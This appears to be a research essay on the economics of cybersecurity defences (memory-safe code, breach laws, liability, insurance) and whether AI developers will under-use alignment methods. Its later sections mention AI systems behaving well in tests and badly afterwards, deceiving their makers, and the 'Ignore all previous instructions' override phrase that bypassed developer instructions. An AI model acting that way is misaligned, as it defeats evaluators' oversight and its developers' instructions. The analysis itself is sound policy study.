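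The new version went into wide use quickly. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, has run on it since 17 June 2026, according to Sumner, and the programmer Simon Willison found evidence of it in his own copy (Willison (2026)). Sumner says Claude Code starts slightly faster on Linux, but otherwise hardly anyone noticed the change. This suggests the translation works, though a few months of use can't show how many flaws an attacker might find in it.

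### How much code is still unsafe

About 4% of Bun's Rust code is in unsafe blocks, many of them single lines that call a C or C++ library. Bun still depends on several of those libraries, including the large engine that runs JavaScript in Apple's Safari browser, so replacing Bun's own code did not fix memory errors in them.

In 2024 CISA and its partner agencies examined 172 important open-source projects and found that 52% contained code in a memory-unsafe language, and that such code made up 55% of all the lines. Google has replaced Chrome's code for reading PNG images and web fonts with Rust versions, but most of the browser is still C++. Android's first production driver in Rust arrived only with version 6.12 of the Linux kernel. Programmers are still adding C++ to Android, and in the first nine months of 2025 the amount of Rust in Google's part of the system grew only slightly faster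 than the amount of C++.

The twenty-one specialists suggest possible requirements. Data centres that keep government systems separate from other customers' systems could have 15 years to become strongly memory-safe, and all network equipment sold after 2034 could be required to meet the same standard. The specialists would accept methods other than Rust, such as CHERI, a processor design that checks memory use in hardware, so that owners could keep much of their C and C++ code. Okhravi, one of the specialists, expects full adoption to take decades. He would start with the most important parts of a system, such as the flight controls of a fighter jet, which he thinks could be memory-safe within about five years.

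## Changing the incentives: disclosure, liability, insurance and product law, 2002 to 2026

Europe's payment rule and CISA's patching orders told organisations which defence to adopt. Governments have also tried broader measures that change what poor security costs a company but let it choose its own defences. In *Understanding Cyber Market Failures*, Healey, Kaplan and McNeill (2025) match such measures to the market failures they are meant to correct, and warn that the research on those failures consists mostly of anecdotes and examples.

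| Measure | Market failure | How it should help |
|---|---|---|
| Breach notification | Hidden quality | Customers learn who lost their data and can leave |
| Liability | Externality | Whoever caused the loss pays for it |
| Product rules | Hidden quality, rush to market | Nobody can undercut rivals by leaving out basic protection |
| Public pledges | Hidden quality | Buyers can compare what vendors have promised |
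| Insurance | Externality, where liability exists | The premium tells a firm what its risk costs |

### Warning people about breaches

In 2002 someone stole information about thousands of California's state employees from a state data centre. The theft helped persuade the legislature to pass SB 1386, which requires organisations to tell California residents when an outsider has obtained their personal information. The law took effect in 2003, and by 2018 every state had a similar law. These laws apply based on where the customer lives, so a shop in Oregon that loses a Californian's data has to follow California's rules.

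Breach notification laws could reduce harm in two ways. A customer who gets a warning can close an account or block new loans in her name, and a company that fears having to send warnings can spend more on security. Breach counts don't show whether either happens, because mandatory reporting raises the recorded number even if the true number falls.

Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, counted the identity thefts that victims reported to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency. The data covered all 50 states in half-year periods from 2002 to 2009, and 45 states had a disclosure law by the end. They compared the change in identity theft in states that had just adopted a law with the change over the same months in states without one, after allowing for population, income, unemployment and other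 kinds of fraud. They found that the laws reduced identity theft by 6.1% on average. An early version with data to 2007 found a 2% reduction, according to Schneier on Security's *State Data Breach Notification Laws*, and a later draft found 5.7%, with a plausible range from 1.7% to 9.8%.

A 6% fall in identity theft is small, but the laws may have had a larger effect on the thefts they could prevent, since thieves also get information from stolen wallets and post. If a quarter of identity thefts began with a company's breach, that fall would mean about 24% fewer thefts of that kind.

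The value of the reduction is just as uncertain. In the draft, Romanosky and colleagues put it at $86.9 million a year, based on an average theft of $6,383 per victim. Victims themselves lost only $422 on average, so banks and other firms would have received most of the benefit. But the calculation covers only thefts that people reported to the FTC, which in 2005 were under 3% of an estimated 8.9 million, so the true saving could have been many times larger.

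Many people did not act on the warnings. In one survey, 44% of identity theft victims had ignored breach letters. When the data broker ChoicePoint offered free credit monitoring to 163,000 people, fewer than 10% accepted. Companies also survived the publicity. TJX, the owner of TJ Maxx, reported costs of $178 million from a breach it disclosed in 2007, and a year later its quarterly profits were up 47%.

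The 2014 breach at Home Depot, the largest American home-improvement chain, let researchers test whether customers punish careless companies. Criminals got in with a supplier's stolen login and took the details of 56 million payment cards. If customers minded, sales should have fallen most at stores where they could easily shop elsewhere. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, used one large bank's debit card records to compare 188 stores within three miles of a Lowe's, the main rival, with 114 stores farther away. They found no difference over the 20 weeks around the announcement.

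Hydari and colleagues' figures for visits make a relative fall of much more than 5% unlikely, but their figures for spending are too imprecise to rule out a fall of around 15%. Earlier research they cite found that another retailer's customers spent less in the part of the business that had suffered a breach, but they moved to another part of the same business, and the effect faded. American banks usually refund card fraud, so Home Depot's customers had little reason to shop elsewhere.

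Lenders may react more strongly than shoppers. *Study* (Lopez, 2025), a news release from the University of Texas at Arlington, describes research led by the accounting professor Chandrani Chatterjee, which found that notification laws can raise businesses' borrowing costs. If lenders charge more to companies with weak security, the laws do make those companies pay for it, though not as legislators intended.

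Over a longer period the benefits look weaker. Vaaler and Greenwood's *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (2023) found a fall in identity theft up to 2010, but none over the whole period from 2005 to 2019. It also found no fall in the number or size of recorded breaches, though breach records have the reporting problem that Romanosky and colleagues avoided. Research on individual firms has found fewer breaches after the laws, so the question remains open. Comparing states may also hide part of the effect, because a national retailer had to warn its Californian customers from 2003 and so had a reason to improve security everywhere, including in states that had not yet passed a law.

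The effect of breach notification laws seems to depend on their details. Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, compared each state with a weighted mix of other states whose earlier figures had followed a similar path. Requiring companies to tell a state regulator as well as their customers cut reports of identity theft by about 10%, as did applying the law to encrypted data. The basic duty to notify customers cut reports by only 3% to 5%. Where companies had to send warnings even about breaches they judged harmless, reports rose by about 5%. That rise may reflect more reporting rather than more theft, since people who receive a warning are more likely to check their accounts and report what they find. The larger effect of telling regulators suggests that disclosure works better when it reaches someone with the power to investigate.

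### Who pays when software fails

Notification also led to lawsuits, because people who learned that a company had lost their data could sue it. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) cites a 2015 survey in which legal costs averaged $1.07 million per breach, compared with $170,000 for sending the notices. These suits were against the company that held the data, and the company that wrote the faulty software usually escaped liability, even when its mistake had let the criminals in.

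Software makers avoid liability mainly through their licences. Customers agree to long terms of service that waive most claims, as Healey and colleagues point out. Microsoft's licence for Windows, for example, limits claims to what the customer paid for the software. American courts also rarely make a careless company pay for purely financial losses it causes to people who have no contract with it.

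Delta Air Lines is testing these limits in court. Delta says the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 cost it about $500 million, while CrowdStrike says the companies' contract caps its liability in the single-digit millions. In 2025 a judge in Georgia let most of Delta's case go ahead, including a claim of gross negligence, to which such a cap may not apply. Few customers lose enough money to justify the cost of a lawsuit like this.

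In March 2023 the Biden administration's National Cybersecurity Strategy said that the market had failed, and called for legislation to stop software makers with market power from disclaiming all liability in their contracts. The legislation would have protected companies from lawsuits if they followed a recognised standard for secure development, and volunteers who wrote free software would not have been responsible for how companies used it. The administration consulted lawyers about how to define the standard, but Congress never passed a law, and the administration left office in January 2025. That June President Trump cancelled a separate plan to require companies selling software to the government to submit evidence of secure development.

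Liability can change firms' behaviour a great deal if victims collect damages. In the worked example based on Gordon and Loeb's model, a firm that counts only its own $1 million loss spends $124,000 on security, and one that must also cover outsiders' $4 million loss spends $400,000. If claims are so hard to prove that outsiders recover only a tenth of their losses, the firm spends about $165,000. Victims of a data breach often can't show which company's breach led to a particular fraud, and Vaaler and Greenwood note that American appeals courts have disagreed about what harm victims must show to sue.

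The European Union has gone further with its revised Product Liability Directive, which replaces rules from 1985. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it will cover products that go on the market after that date. It treats software as a product, so a person harmed by a faulty program can claim against the maker without proving carelessness. The claimant must still show that the program was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but a court can presume either if the technical evidence makes proof excessively difficult. A licence can't exclude the claim. The maker is liable even if a hacker exploited the flaw, and it is also liable for defects caused by its failure to supply security updates. A court may reduce the compensation if the victim neglected to install an update.

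The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property, and the destruction of data not used for work. A family could claim compensation if ransomware exploited a defect and destroyed its photographs. The directive doesn't cover a company's lost business, so it would not help an airline in Delta's position. It also doesn't cover the leak of private information, which was the main harm to the people whose records criminals took from Equifax and Change Healthcare. Those people would have to rely on privacy law, and the directive would leave most of the cost of the best-known attacks with the victims.

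### Product rules and public promises

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets minimum security requirements that products must meet before anyone can sell them, whereas liability lets a maker decide how much risk to take and pay for the results. The Act applies to software and hardware that connect, directly or indirectly, to another device or a network, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act*. Cars, medical devices and some other products have their own rules.

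Most of the duties start on 11 December 2027. From then on, makers will have to do the following:

- Ship products without known flaws that attackers could exploit, and with secure default settings.
- Supply free security updates for at least five years, unless people would normally use the product for a shorter time.
- Install those updates automatically by default where that suits the product, and let users opt out.

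The Cyber Resilience Act requires some measures that had worked when companies adopted them voluntarily, such as Chrome's automatic updates, and fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover. It also weakens the reward for shipping first and fixing later, because every rival faces the same minimum. But most makers will assess their own products, without even the vendor-chosen inspectors that Anderson criticised in the Common Criteria. The credibility of their claims will therefore depend on the threat of fines.

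One set of duties has applied since 11 September 2026. A maker must notify a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, when it learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product or that a severe incident has affected the product's security (Ravia and Hammer, 2026, *EU Cyber Reporting Obligations Take Effect on September 11*). It must send a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72, both through one ENISA website. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* gives an email address for use only when ENISA has declared that site offline.

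Dozens of security specialists objected to this duty in 2023, while the Act was still a draft. They feared that a collection of reports on unpatched flaws would attract spies and criminals, and that governments might use the flaws themselves. The final text lets authorities delay sharing a report in some circumstances, and the European Commission set out the conditions in December 2025, according to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

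The duty is too new to have shown results. Many companies may not have known about it. Greenbone's *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026) cites a survey in which 66% of software producers were unfamiliar with the Act, up from the year before. Greenbone sells tools for finding flaws and gains from alarm about the deadline, but the Linux Foundation and a security group that works with it ran the survey. The reports go to authorities, not buyers, so they will do little to help a clinic choose between two booking systems.

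In the United States, 68 software companies signed CISA's public Secure by Design pledge in May 2024, according to GovCIO Media's *68 Software Firms Sign CISA's Secure-by-Design Pledge*. They had a year to show progress on seven goals, including expanding the use of MFA, eliminating default passwords, reducing whole classes of flaws such as memory errors, and getting customers to install patches faster. The pledge is not legally binding, according to ITPro's *Nearly 70 software vendors sign up to CISA's cyber resilience program*.

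Signers pledged measurable improvement, but the goals set no figures, so a company could have met the first one by raising its customers' use of MFA from 10% to 11%. Signers could publish progress reports, which CISA lists with a notice that it does not endorse the companies or their products. After six months Jack Cable, who helped lead the work at CISA and so was judging his own project, said in The Record's *CISA's Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress* that the pledge had "exceeded expectations".

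The reports also can't show what companies would have done without the pledge. Amazon Web Services, one of the signers, said that its customers had added MFA to more than 750,000 main administrator accounts between April and October 2024. But it had already announced in October 2023 that it would begin requiring MFA on such accounts. Companies with good news to report were probably the most eager to sign.

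Two of the officials behind the initiative, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, left CISA in April 2025. The number of signers kept growing and had reached 367 by June 2026, according to Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026), which recommends that buyers use the list to question vendors. This is sensible because a specific public promise gives customers something to ask about, though it doesn't show whether the vendor has kept it.

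CISA has compared the initiative to car safety. People knew for decades that cars needed seat belts and stronger frames, but little changed until campaigners such as Ralph Nader linked car design to road deaths in the 1960s. In 1966 Congress gave the government power to set safety standards for cars, and seat belts soon became compulsory in new ones, so the comparison supports compulsory rules at least as well as pledges.

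### Whether insurers reward safety

Insurance could in theory identify and reward good security, which is difficult to do through pledges or regulation. An insurer pays when a customer suffers a breach, so it has a reason to learn which precautions work and to charge careful customers less. In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security invited experts to discuss how to help the cyber insurance market grow. It hoped that companies would improve their security to get cheaper cover, as people install smoke detectors to get cheaper fire insurance.

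Schwarcz and Wolff, law and cybersecurity professors, argue that insurance mostly didn't push companies to improve their security. The market grew, but most insurers based premiums on a company's revenue and industry and gave little weight to its security, partly because they had poor data and relied on questionnaires that can't show how well a firm has set up its defences. Companies kept many incidents secret, and criminals changed their methods, so past claims were a poor guide to future ones. A wave of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 took insurers by surprise, and they raised prices sharply. Insurers also avoided collecting detailed incident reports, because lawyers for people harmed by a breach might obtain the reports and use them against the insured company.

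Insurance premiums that don't closely reflect a company's security can leave it with less reason to protect itself than if it had no insurance. For example, an uninsured firm might face a 10% chance each year of a breach costing $1 million, and be able to halve that chance by spending $30,000 a year on protection. The protection is worth buying because it saves the firm an average of $50,000 a year. If the firm insures itself for everything above the first $100,000, at a premium based only on its size and industry, the protection saves it only $5,000 a year. It would then be worth buying only if the insurer, which would save $45,000 a year in claims, lowered the premium by more than $25,000.

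Insurers can also refuse to cover a firm that lacks a particular defence, as many did to firms without MFA after the Colonial Pipeline attack. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers with making MFA standard. That pressure stops once a firm meets the condition, whereas premiums that tracked risk would reward each further improvement. Marsh McLennan found that firms with full MFA were only about 29% less likely to suffer a successful attack, which may also explain why insurers offered no large discounts for it.

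Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI liability to follow the same pattern. If a law makes developers pay for the harm their systems cause, developers will buy insurance, and their incentive to prevent harm will depend on how insurers price the policies. Insurers have few records of AI harms, and the technology changes so quickly that old records may not help. Judging whether a model is safe takes expertise that most insurers lack, and paying for it would put an insurer at a disadvantage in a fast-growing market. Many businesses also rely on the same few models, so one fault could produce claims from a large share of an insurer's customers at once. Schwarcz and Wolff therefore prefer rules that apply before harm occurs, such as compulsory tests, audits and incident reports.

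Some people who are building an AI insurance business disagree. Cristian Trout replies to Schwarcz and Wolff in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026). He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which develops safety standards and audits for insurers, though he says he finished the research before joining and that the company did not pay for it. He made a similar case with two of AIUC's founders, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*. All three would gain if AI developers had to buy insurance.

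Trout's strongest evidence is that cyber insurance has improved. Insurers now scan customers' systems continuously, with help from cloud companies, and agree on requiring MFA and some other controls. They could also test an AI system directly by trying to make it misbehave, which costs far less than testing a nuclear power station to destruction. But CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a proper way to verify what customers tell insurers. It adds that insurers can't see which AI models a customer is running or whether the customer's safeguards exist. External scans can find an unpatched server but can't show whether a company's staff follow its rules for using an AI system.

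Trout also argues that crude prices are better than none, because a premium that rises with a developer's size makes it pay more as it takes on more business, which discourages a reckless race. This is true, but two developers of the same size would pay the same whether or not they used a costly alignment method, so the premium would give neither a reason to be safer than the other.

For rare disasters, Trout points to nuclear power. In the 1970s American insurers estimated one serious incident for every 400 years of reactor operation, while a government report estimated one for every 20,000. The insurers' estimate was much closer to the actual rate. But reactors changed slowly, and the law required their owners to carry insurance and settled in advance who would pay for an accident. AI developers have no such arrangement, and Trout reports that OpenAI and Anthropic can't buy as much insurance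 as they want.

Trout concedes that insurance won't work well without government help. He says cyber insurers have sometimes supplied lawyers who stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the customer, so that no evidence of negligence would exist. He wants disclosure rules and clearer liability to prevent this in AI. He also wants AI developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, which would give each developer a reason to check the others' precautions. This checking would have to be the main benefit, because Trout accepts that pooling losses does little for disasters of this size. If five developers shared a $50 billion loss equally, each would still owe $10 billion.

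## The cybersecurity record as an argument about AI safety, and how well it fits

Schwarcz, Wolff and Trout disagree about insurance, but all three think that AI developers will take too little care unless something besides ordinary competition pushes them. The history of software security is one reason to think so. Set out as an argument, it runs as follows:

1. Memory-safe languages, prompt patching and MFA went unused for years, although specialists knew that they worked, where the people deciding did not bear the harm or could not prove to buyers that their product was safer.
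2. Frontier developers do not bear most of the harm that their AI systems could do, and they cannot prove to buyers that their systems are safer.
3. So frontier developers will under-use alignment methods, even ones that work, unless something changes their incentives.

This is an argument from analogy, so the conclusion could be false even if both premises were true, because AI might differ from security in some way that matters more than the resemblance. "Under-use" here means only that developers will use alignment methods less than would be best for everyone, since in Gordon and Loeb's model even a well-run firm turns down some defences that work.

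### How well the record supports the first premise

Some of the cases fit the premise and some do not.

| Who decided | Did they bear most of the harm? | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of browsers and operating systems, before Rust | No, their users did | Kept writing C and C++ |
| Snowflake, before the thefts of 2024 | No, its customers did | Left each user to turn on MFA |
| American banks around 1990 | Yes, for disputed withdrawals | Bought less PIN protection than British banks, which could pass fraud on to customers |
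| Gmail users who had recovered a hijacked account | Yes | Only 3.1% turned on MFA |
| Google, from 2019 | No, phone owners did | Moved Android's new code to memory-safe languages |

Software makers and Snowflake behaved as the premise predicts. The American banks and the Gmail users had good reason to protect themselves but mostly didn't, while Google acted largely for other people's benefit and learned only later that Rust also saved its engineers time. Since bearing the harm was neither necessary nor sufficient for adopting a defence, the record supports a weaker premise, that a defence is more likely to go unused when whoever decides whether to use it has little to lose.

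Microsoft's security defaults brought MFA to nearly all of its new business customers without changing who paid for a break-in, so some of the earlier delay in adopting it must have come from inattention. That part of the adoption gap may not carry over to AI, because a company that employs alignment researchers is unlikely to overlook an alignment method the way a small firm can overlook a setting in its email software.

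### Who makes the argument about AI

Writers on AI more often defend the second premise than the whole argument. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, lists market failures among the four main obstacles to managing AI risk. If someone uses an AI system to make intimate images of a real person, for example, the harm falls on the victim, and the developer may bear none of it. Developers also keep to themselves much of what they know about safety problems in training and the results of internal tests. A company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious one. Bengio and colleagues word these points carefully and recommend no policy, so their review supports the second premise but does not draw the argument's conclusion.

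Askell, Brundage and Hadfield reached a similar view in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), when all three worked at OpenAI. Companies normally make safe products because buyers avoid dangerous ones, courts award damages and regulators set rules, but they thought all three pressures were weaker in AI. Buyers can't inspect a complex model. Passengers can't inspect a plane's software either, but regulators check it for them.

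An anonymous expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, wrote that a developer whose AI could automate the whole economy stands to earn trillions, but that nobody would hold the developer liable if the same AI caused human extinction. The expert described the result as "privatized profits but socialized harms". This is one respondent's comment, not a finding of the survey.

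Some people with a background in security have applied its lessons to AI. *Security Mindset*, a 2022 post by a specialist who had worked in attacking and defending computer systems since 2000, describes support from an organisation's leaders as the most reliable predictor of how many security defects its software had. Its author equates that support with incentives. One employer threatened to dismiss any developer who closed a report of a security defect without fixing it. The author expects the same to hold for alignment, where the priorities of whichever organisation gets there first would matter most. The post describes one person's experience and gives no figures, but it agrees with what Schneier wrote about security in general. Schneier added that economic incentives would not change until political ones did, and that political incentives depend on what voters demand.

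Other industries offer similar lessons. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) lists hazards common to past disasters involving complex technology, including a constant rush, misaligned incentives, standards that companies can easily game, and compliance for show. The last of these would be a problem even if every developer officially adopted an alignment method. UnitedHealth had a company-wide MFA policy when criminals entered Change Healthcare through a portal that lacked MFA.

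### Whether optional methods could make things worse

Research reduces risk only when companies and governments adopt its results, as Michael Dickens points out in a survey of AI safety work for the research group Rethink Priorities. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, a 2026 forum post, goes much further and claims that research can do harm when nobody has to use it. (P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction.) The post has four premises:

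- Developers with more capable AI improve it faster than developers with less capable AI.
- Cautious developers improve their AI more slowly than reckless ones.
- Reckless developers are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
- Without strong political advocacy, cautious developers will adopt more of the new safety methods than reckless ones.

If all four are true, each new optional method slows the careful companies and leaves the careless ones further ahead. Suppose two developers, one careful and one careless, each release a model every six months, and a new method adds a month to the careful one's cycle. After three years the careless developer has released six models and the careful one five. Investors then prefer the leader, and its more capable AI also helps it build the next model, so the gap widens.

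The cybersecurity record supports only part of the post's argument, which doesn't rely on it. Publishing a patch puts anyone who doesn't install it in more danger, because attackers can study the fix. But a new alignment method wouldn't by itself make a rival's model more dangerous. The harm would come entirely from the race between companies, so it depends on how much the method slows down the ones that use it.

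As an invented example, suppose a catastrophe has a 10% chance if the reckless developer leads and a 4% chance if the cautious one does, and that each is equally likely to lead. The overall risk is 7%. A new method then cuts the cautious developer's figure to 2%. If the delay raises the reckless developer's chance of leading to 60%, the overall risk falls to 6.8%, but if it raises that chance to 70%, the overall risk rises to 7.6%. The method increases the overall risk only if the reckless developer's chance of leading goes above 62.5%.

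The post's author thinks the claim that caution is slow is perhaps the weakest of the four, and lists ways it might be wrong. The methods might add little burden, careless developers might suffer failures that set them back further, and business customers might prefer a safer supplier. Even the least careful developer might adopt some of the research, which would make every company safer. Rust is an example of a safety measure that was less of a burden than expected, since Google's engineers spent about 25% less time in code review with it than with C++.

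### The case that developers will use what works

People who expect developers to adopt good safety methods usually appeal to the developers' self-interest. In a 2025 online exchange about how to spend money on AI governance, a commenter argued that safe AI is easier to sell than unsafe AI, and that a company is worth nothing to its shareholders if they are all dead. On this view, if researchers solved alignment without too high an alignment tax, the leading developers would use the solution.

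The reply came from a campaigner whose whole case for regulation was that developers have bad private incentives. He conceded that industry would voluntarily adopt most good technical ideas soon after their invention. He disagreed with people who wanted to spend more on studying AI policy and less on lobbying for it, and the commenter agreed with him about that after reading more of his writing. Neither of them claimed that the market alone would make AI safe.

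The campaigner's position is consistent because adopting a technique and delaying a release are different decisions. His complaint was that executives gain more from an early release than they lose if it does harm, so they test too little. A company with those incentives would use a method that took a week and didn't reduce performance, but might still refuse one that took six months. Software makers did this when they added stack canaries, which required only a newer compiler, but kept writing C++.

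Optimists could add that the people deciding whether to adopt AI safety techniques are unusually well informed. Many administrators who ran unpatched servers did not know how the flaw worked, while a frontier developer employs people who study the dangers full time, and they and their families would be among the victims of a catastrophe. Askell and colleagues regard the assumption that companies care only about profit as a deliberate worst case, since employees and investors also care about how products affect people. They warn that the assumption can be self-fulfilling. The three defences mostly required some effort from many people for a small benefit, whereas an alignment method would require more effort from a few companies to avoid losing everything.

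Self-interest is a weaker safeguard when the probability of disaster is small. Suppose that skipping a safety method raises a developer's chance of winning a $100 billion market by 20 percentage points and the chance of a catastrophe by one point. Skipping it is worth $20 billion on average. If the company is worth $500 billion, the added danger costs its owners $5 billion on average, so they come out $15 billion ahead, while everyone else also bears the added risk. Concern for their own lives should make the staff more cautious, but they may accept the risk if they believe a rival would take it anyway.

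Developers could also misjudge when a method becomes necessary. In *Reshaping the AI Industry*, Ruthenis (2022) imagines a trick that completely solves alignment but raises the computing power needed to train any model by 10%. The industry might adopt it or ignore it, or the leading companies might promise to use it as soon as their models became dangerous and then fail to notice when that happened. Even well-informed executives with a lot to lose could make that mistake. Roughly a third of the administrators in Rescorla's study waited for a worm before patching, and an AI developer might get less warning than they did.

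### A few developers instead of millions of users

MFA needed action from hundreds of millions of people, and patching needed it from the owner of every server. Only a few companies train the most capable AI models, and each decides for all of its users. That should make adopting safety techniques easier, as it did with Microsoft's security defaults. Askell and colleagues think that companies are more likely to cooperate on safety when they trust one another, share the gains, and lose little if a rival breaks its word. Cooperation should be easier too, because trust is easier to build among a few companies than among millions.

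But small numbers help less if safety depends on the least careful developer, as flood protection depends on the lowest stretch of wall in Hirshleifer's example. If five developers each have an independent 90% chance of adopting a method, the chance that all five adopt it is only about 59%. When 90% of people use MFA, the other 10% bear most of the harm from not using it, but a catastrophe caused by the one developer that didn't adopt the method would also harm people who aren't its customers.

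The companies that successfully imposed a defence also had little to fear from competitors. GitHub could require MFA because its users would have found it hard to leave, whereas a frontier developer's customers can switch to a rival. Concentration also creates a danger. Bengio and colleagues note that a small number of models now underlie services that affect billions of people, so one fault can affect them all, much as one faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million computers.

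### Harm to the maker's own product

An AI system that misbehaves can embarrass its maker and drive customers away, which gives the maker a reason to fix it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this incentive for a company that supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses money or reputation. Both the supplier and the agencies can pay for more safety training, but each extra amount of training data prevents fewer accidents than the one before. The curve for these diminishing returns is mathematically identical to one of Gordon and Loeb's two families of curves.

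Competition generally made the agencies spend more on safety than would have maximised their combined profits. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from the others, so part of its gain comes at their expense. But the supplier may spend too little, because it receives only part of the value it creates. Suppose extra training would cost the supplier $80,000 and save each of three agencies $40,000. The training is worth $120,000 in total, but if bargaining lets the supplier collect only half of that in higher fees, it would lose $20,000 and so won't provide the training.

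Tsoy's results support the optimists where the buyer suffers from the failure and can trace it. The model behind them leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that more safety training never makes an AI less useful, so the alignment tax discourages no one. It counts harm to third parties only if that harm also hurts the agencies.

Security vendors had similarly mixed incentives. A memory error that crashed a program every week lost them customers, but one that did nothing until an attacker sent an unusual message could go unfixed for years. Even a known breach often cost a company little. Home Depot's customers kept shopping there and TJX's profits rose after their breaches. An AI system's rudeness or bad advice resembles the weekly crash, while a tendency to deceive people in rare circumstances is closer to the hidden flaw. The argument from the security record applies mainly to methods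 that guard against hidden failures.

### Failures without warning

Attackers test security every day, and the damage they do has often prompted people to act. Administrators patched after the Slapper worm, Google users turned on MFA after Mat Honan described being hacked, and insurers tightened their conditions after a wave of ransomware. But the worst AI failure might come without a smaller one first to prompt action. *Security Mindset* makes this point, noting that there will be no share price to watch and no fire alarm.

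This difference makes the argument stronger, since it removes something that helped the three defences spread. It is also less complete than it looks, because security specialists have long had to work with evidence that attackers try to hide. Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* that malicious software often checks whether it is running on an analyst's test machine and behaves harmlessly if so. Much ransomware from Russian groups does nothing on a computer with a Russian keyboard. An AI system could similarly behave well in tests and badly afterwards, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use.

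Some AI harms do become public, as when Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that attackers had tricked its Claude models into carrying out much of a sophisticated cyberattack. *AI Safety is a Market Failure*, a commentary from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, argues that markets punish such disclosures, because the company that discloses risks its valuation and reputation while competitors that stay silent lose nothing. Companies had the same reason to hide thefts of customer records until California required them to notify the people affected.

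### Whether any alignment method is well understood

The most serious difference concerns the word "known" in the first premise. A column in Communications of the ACM calls memory errors "almost entirely avoidable" with existing technology. Rust's compiler, for example, rejects programs under rules that hold for every input. By contrast, Bengio and colleagues report that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. They cite a study in which models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well as the original models on standard tests.

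Williams-King and colleagues compare today's safety training to the long effort to protect C programs without replacing C. A memory attack works because the computer doesn't separate a user's data from the program's instructions. A language model has a similar weakness, since it receives the developer's instructions and the user's text as one stream of words. For 22 months, until July 2024, users could get past the developer's instructions to OpenAI's models by typing "Ignore all previous instructions". Developers can block such a phrase once they know of it, but many others may work.

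*Security Mindset* describes the same pattern in web security. Every year its author reported the same flaw to one client, and every year the client blocked only the latest attack. Web applications eventually got rid of buffer overflows by no longer giving programmers direct control of memory. Nobody has yet found an equivalent step for AI. Even where strong assurance is possible, it can be expensive. NASA spent about $30 million a year on a 400,000-line program, or $75 a line, to get down to about four bugs, compared with 6,000 to 20,000 in ordinary software of that size.

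One reply is that patching and MFA don't offer guarantees either. MFA stopped 98.6% of the attacks in which Microsoft's researchers knew that the attacker had the password, and it is still considered proven. An alignment method could likewise be well understood without offering a guarantee. But the MFA figure comes from thousands of real attacks, and there is no comparable set of cases for a model that would deceive its makers only when the stakes were high.

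The argument can also be read as a conditional claim that if a method worked, developers would under-use it. The lack of such a method today does not refute this claim, but it limits what the argument can show about present behaviour. A developer that declines a half-tested method may be neglecting safety, or may be better off waiting, as some administrators were when the first OpenSSL repair was faulty. Only a separate test of the method can settle which is true.

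*Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) suggests borrowing cybersecurity's practice of using several layers of defence and assuming that one will fail. That approach suits imperfect methods, but it depends on being able to contain the damage and recover. A hospital can restore its files from a backup after ransomware, but there may be no equivalent for the most extreme AI failures.

### How much time there is

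The adoption gaps in security lasted years or decades, and people lived with the losses in the meantime. Bengio and colleagues observe that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major laws usually take years to draft and put into effect. Europe's payment rule took six years to come fully into force, and even Google's automatic enrolment took about nine months. If dangerous AI systems arrived within five years, a method that needed ten years to spread would come too late to help.

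The defences also became more practical over time. Some programming languages have prevented memory errors since the 1960s, but only since 2015 has Rust done so without slowing programs down much. Alignment methods may not get decades to mature, so developers could truthfully say they are too crude when they are needed.

On the other hand, AI developers have less to replace. Google needed five years to cut Android's memory flaws by 84% because most of the old code stayed in use. Frontier developers release new models often, and a safety method they apply to the next model reaches every customer who switches to it. The exception is open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. The developer can't recall those copies, so they are the closest AI equivalent of the unpatched machines that WannaCry infected.

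### Whether the three defences were picked because they spread slowly

Memory safety, patching and MFA are the examples someone would pick to illustrate slow adoption, so they don't show how common it is. Other defences spread faster, including SSH, stack canaries and Chrome's automatic updates. The forum post *How much does cybersecurity reduce AI risk?* notes that software has generally become more secure over the last few decades, and that safety-critical systems now use seL4, an operating system core that its developers have mathematically proved correct.

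Suppose specialists had found 30 sound defences since 1980 and 24 of them had spread within five years. A story about the three slowest would be dramatic, but judging by the whole list, a new defence would still have an 80% chance of spreading within five years. A real list would be hard to draw up, because people stop discussing a defence once everyone has it and forget the ones that never caught on.

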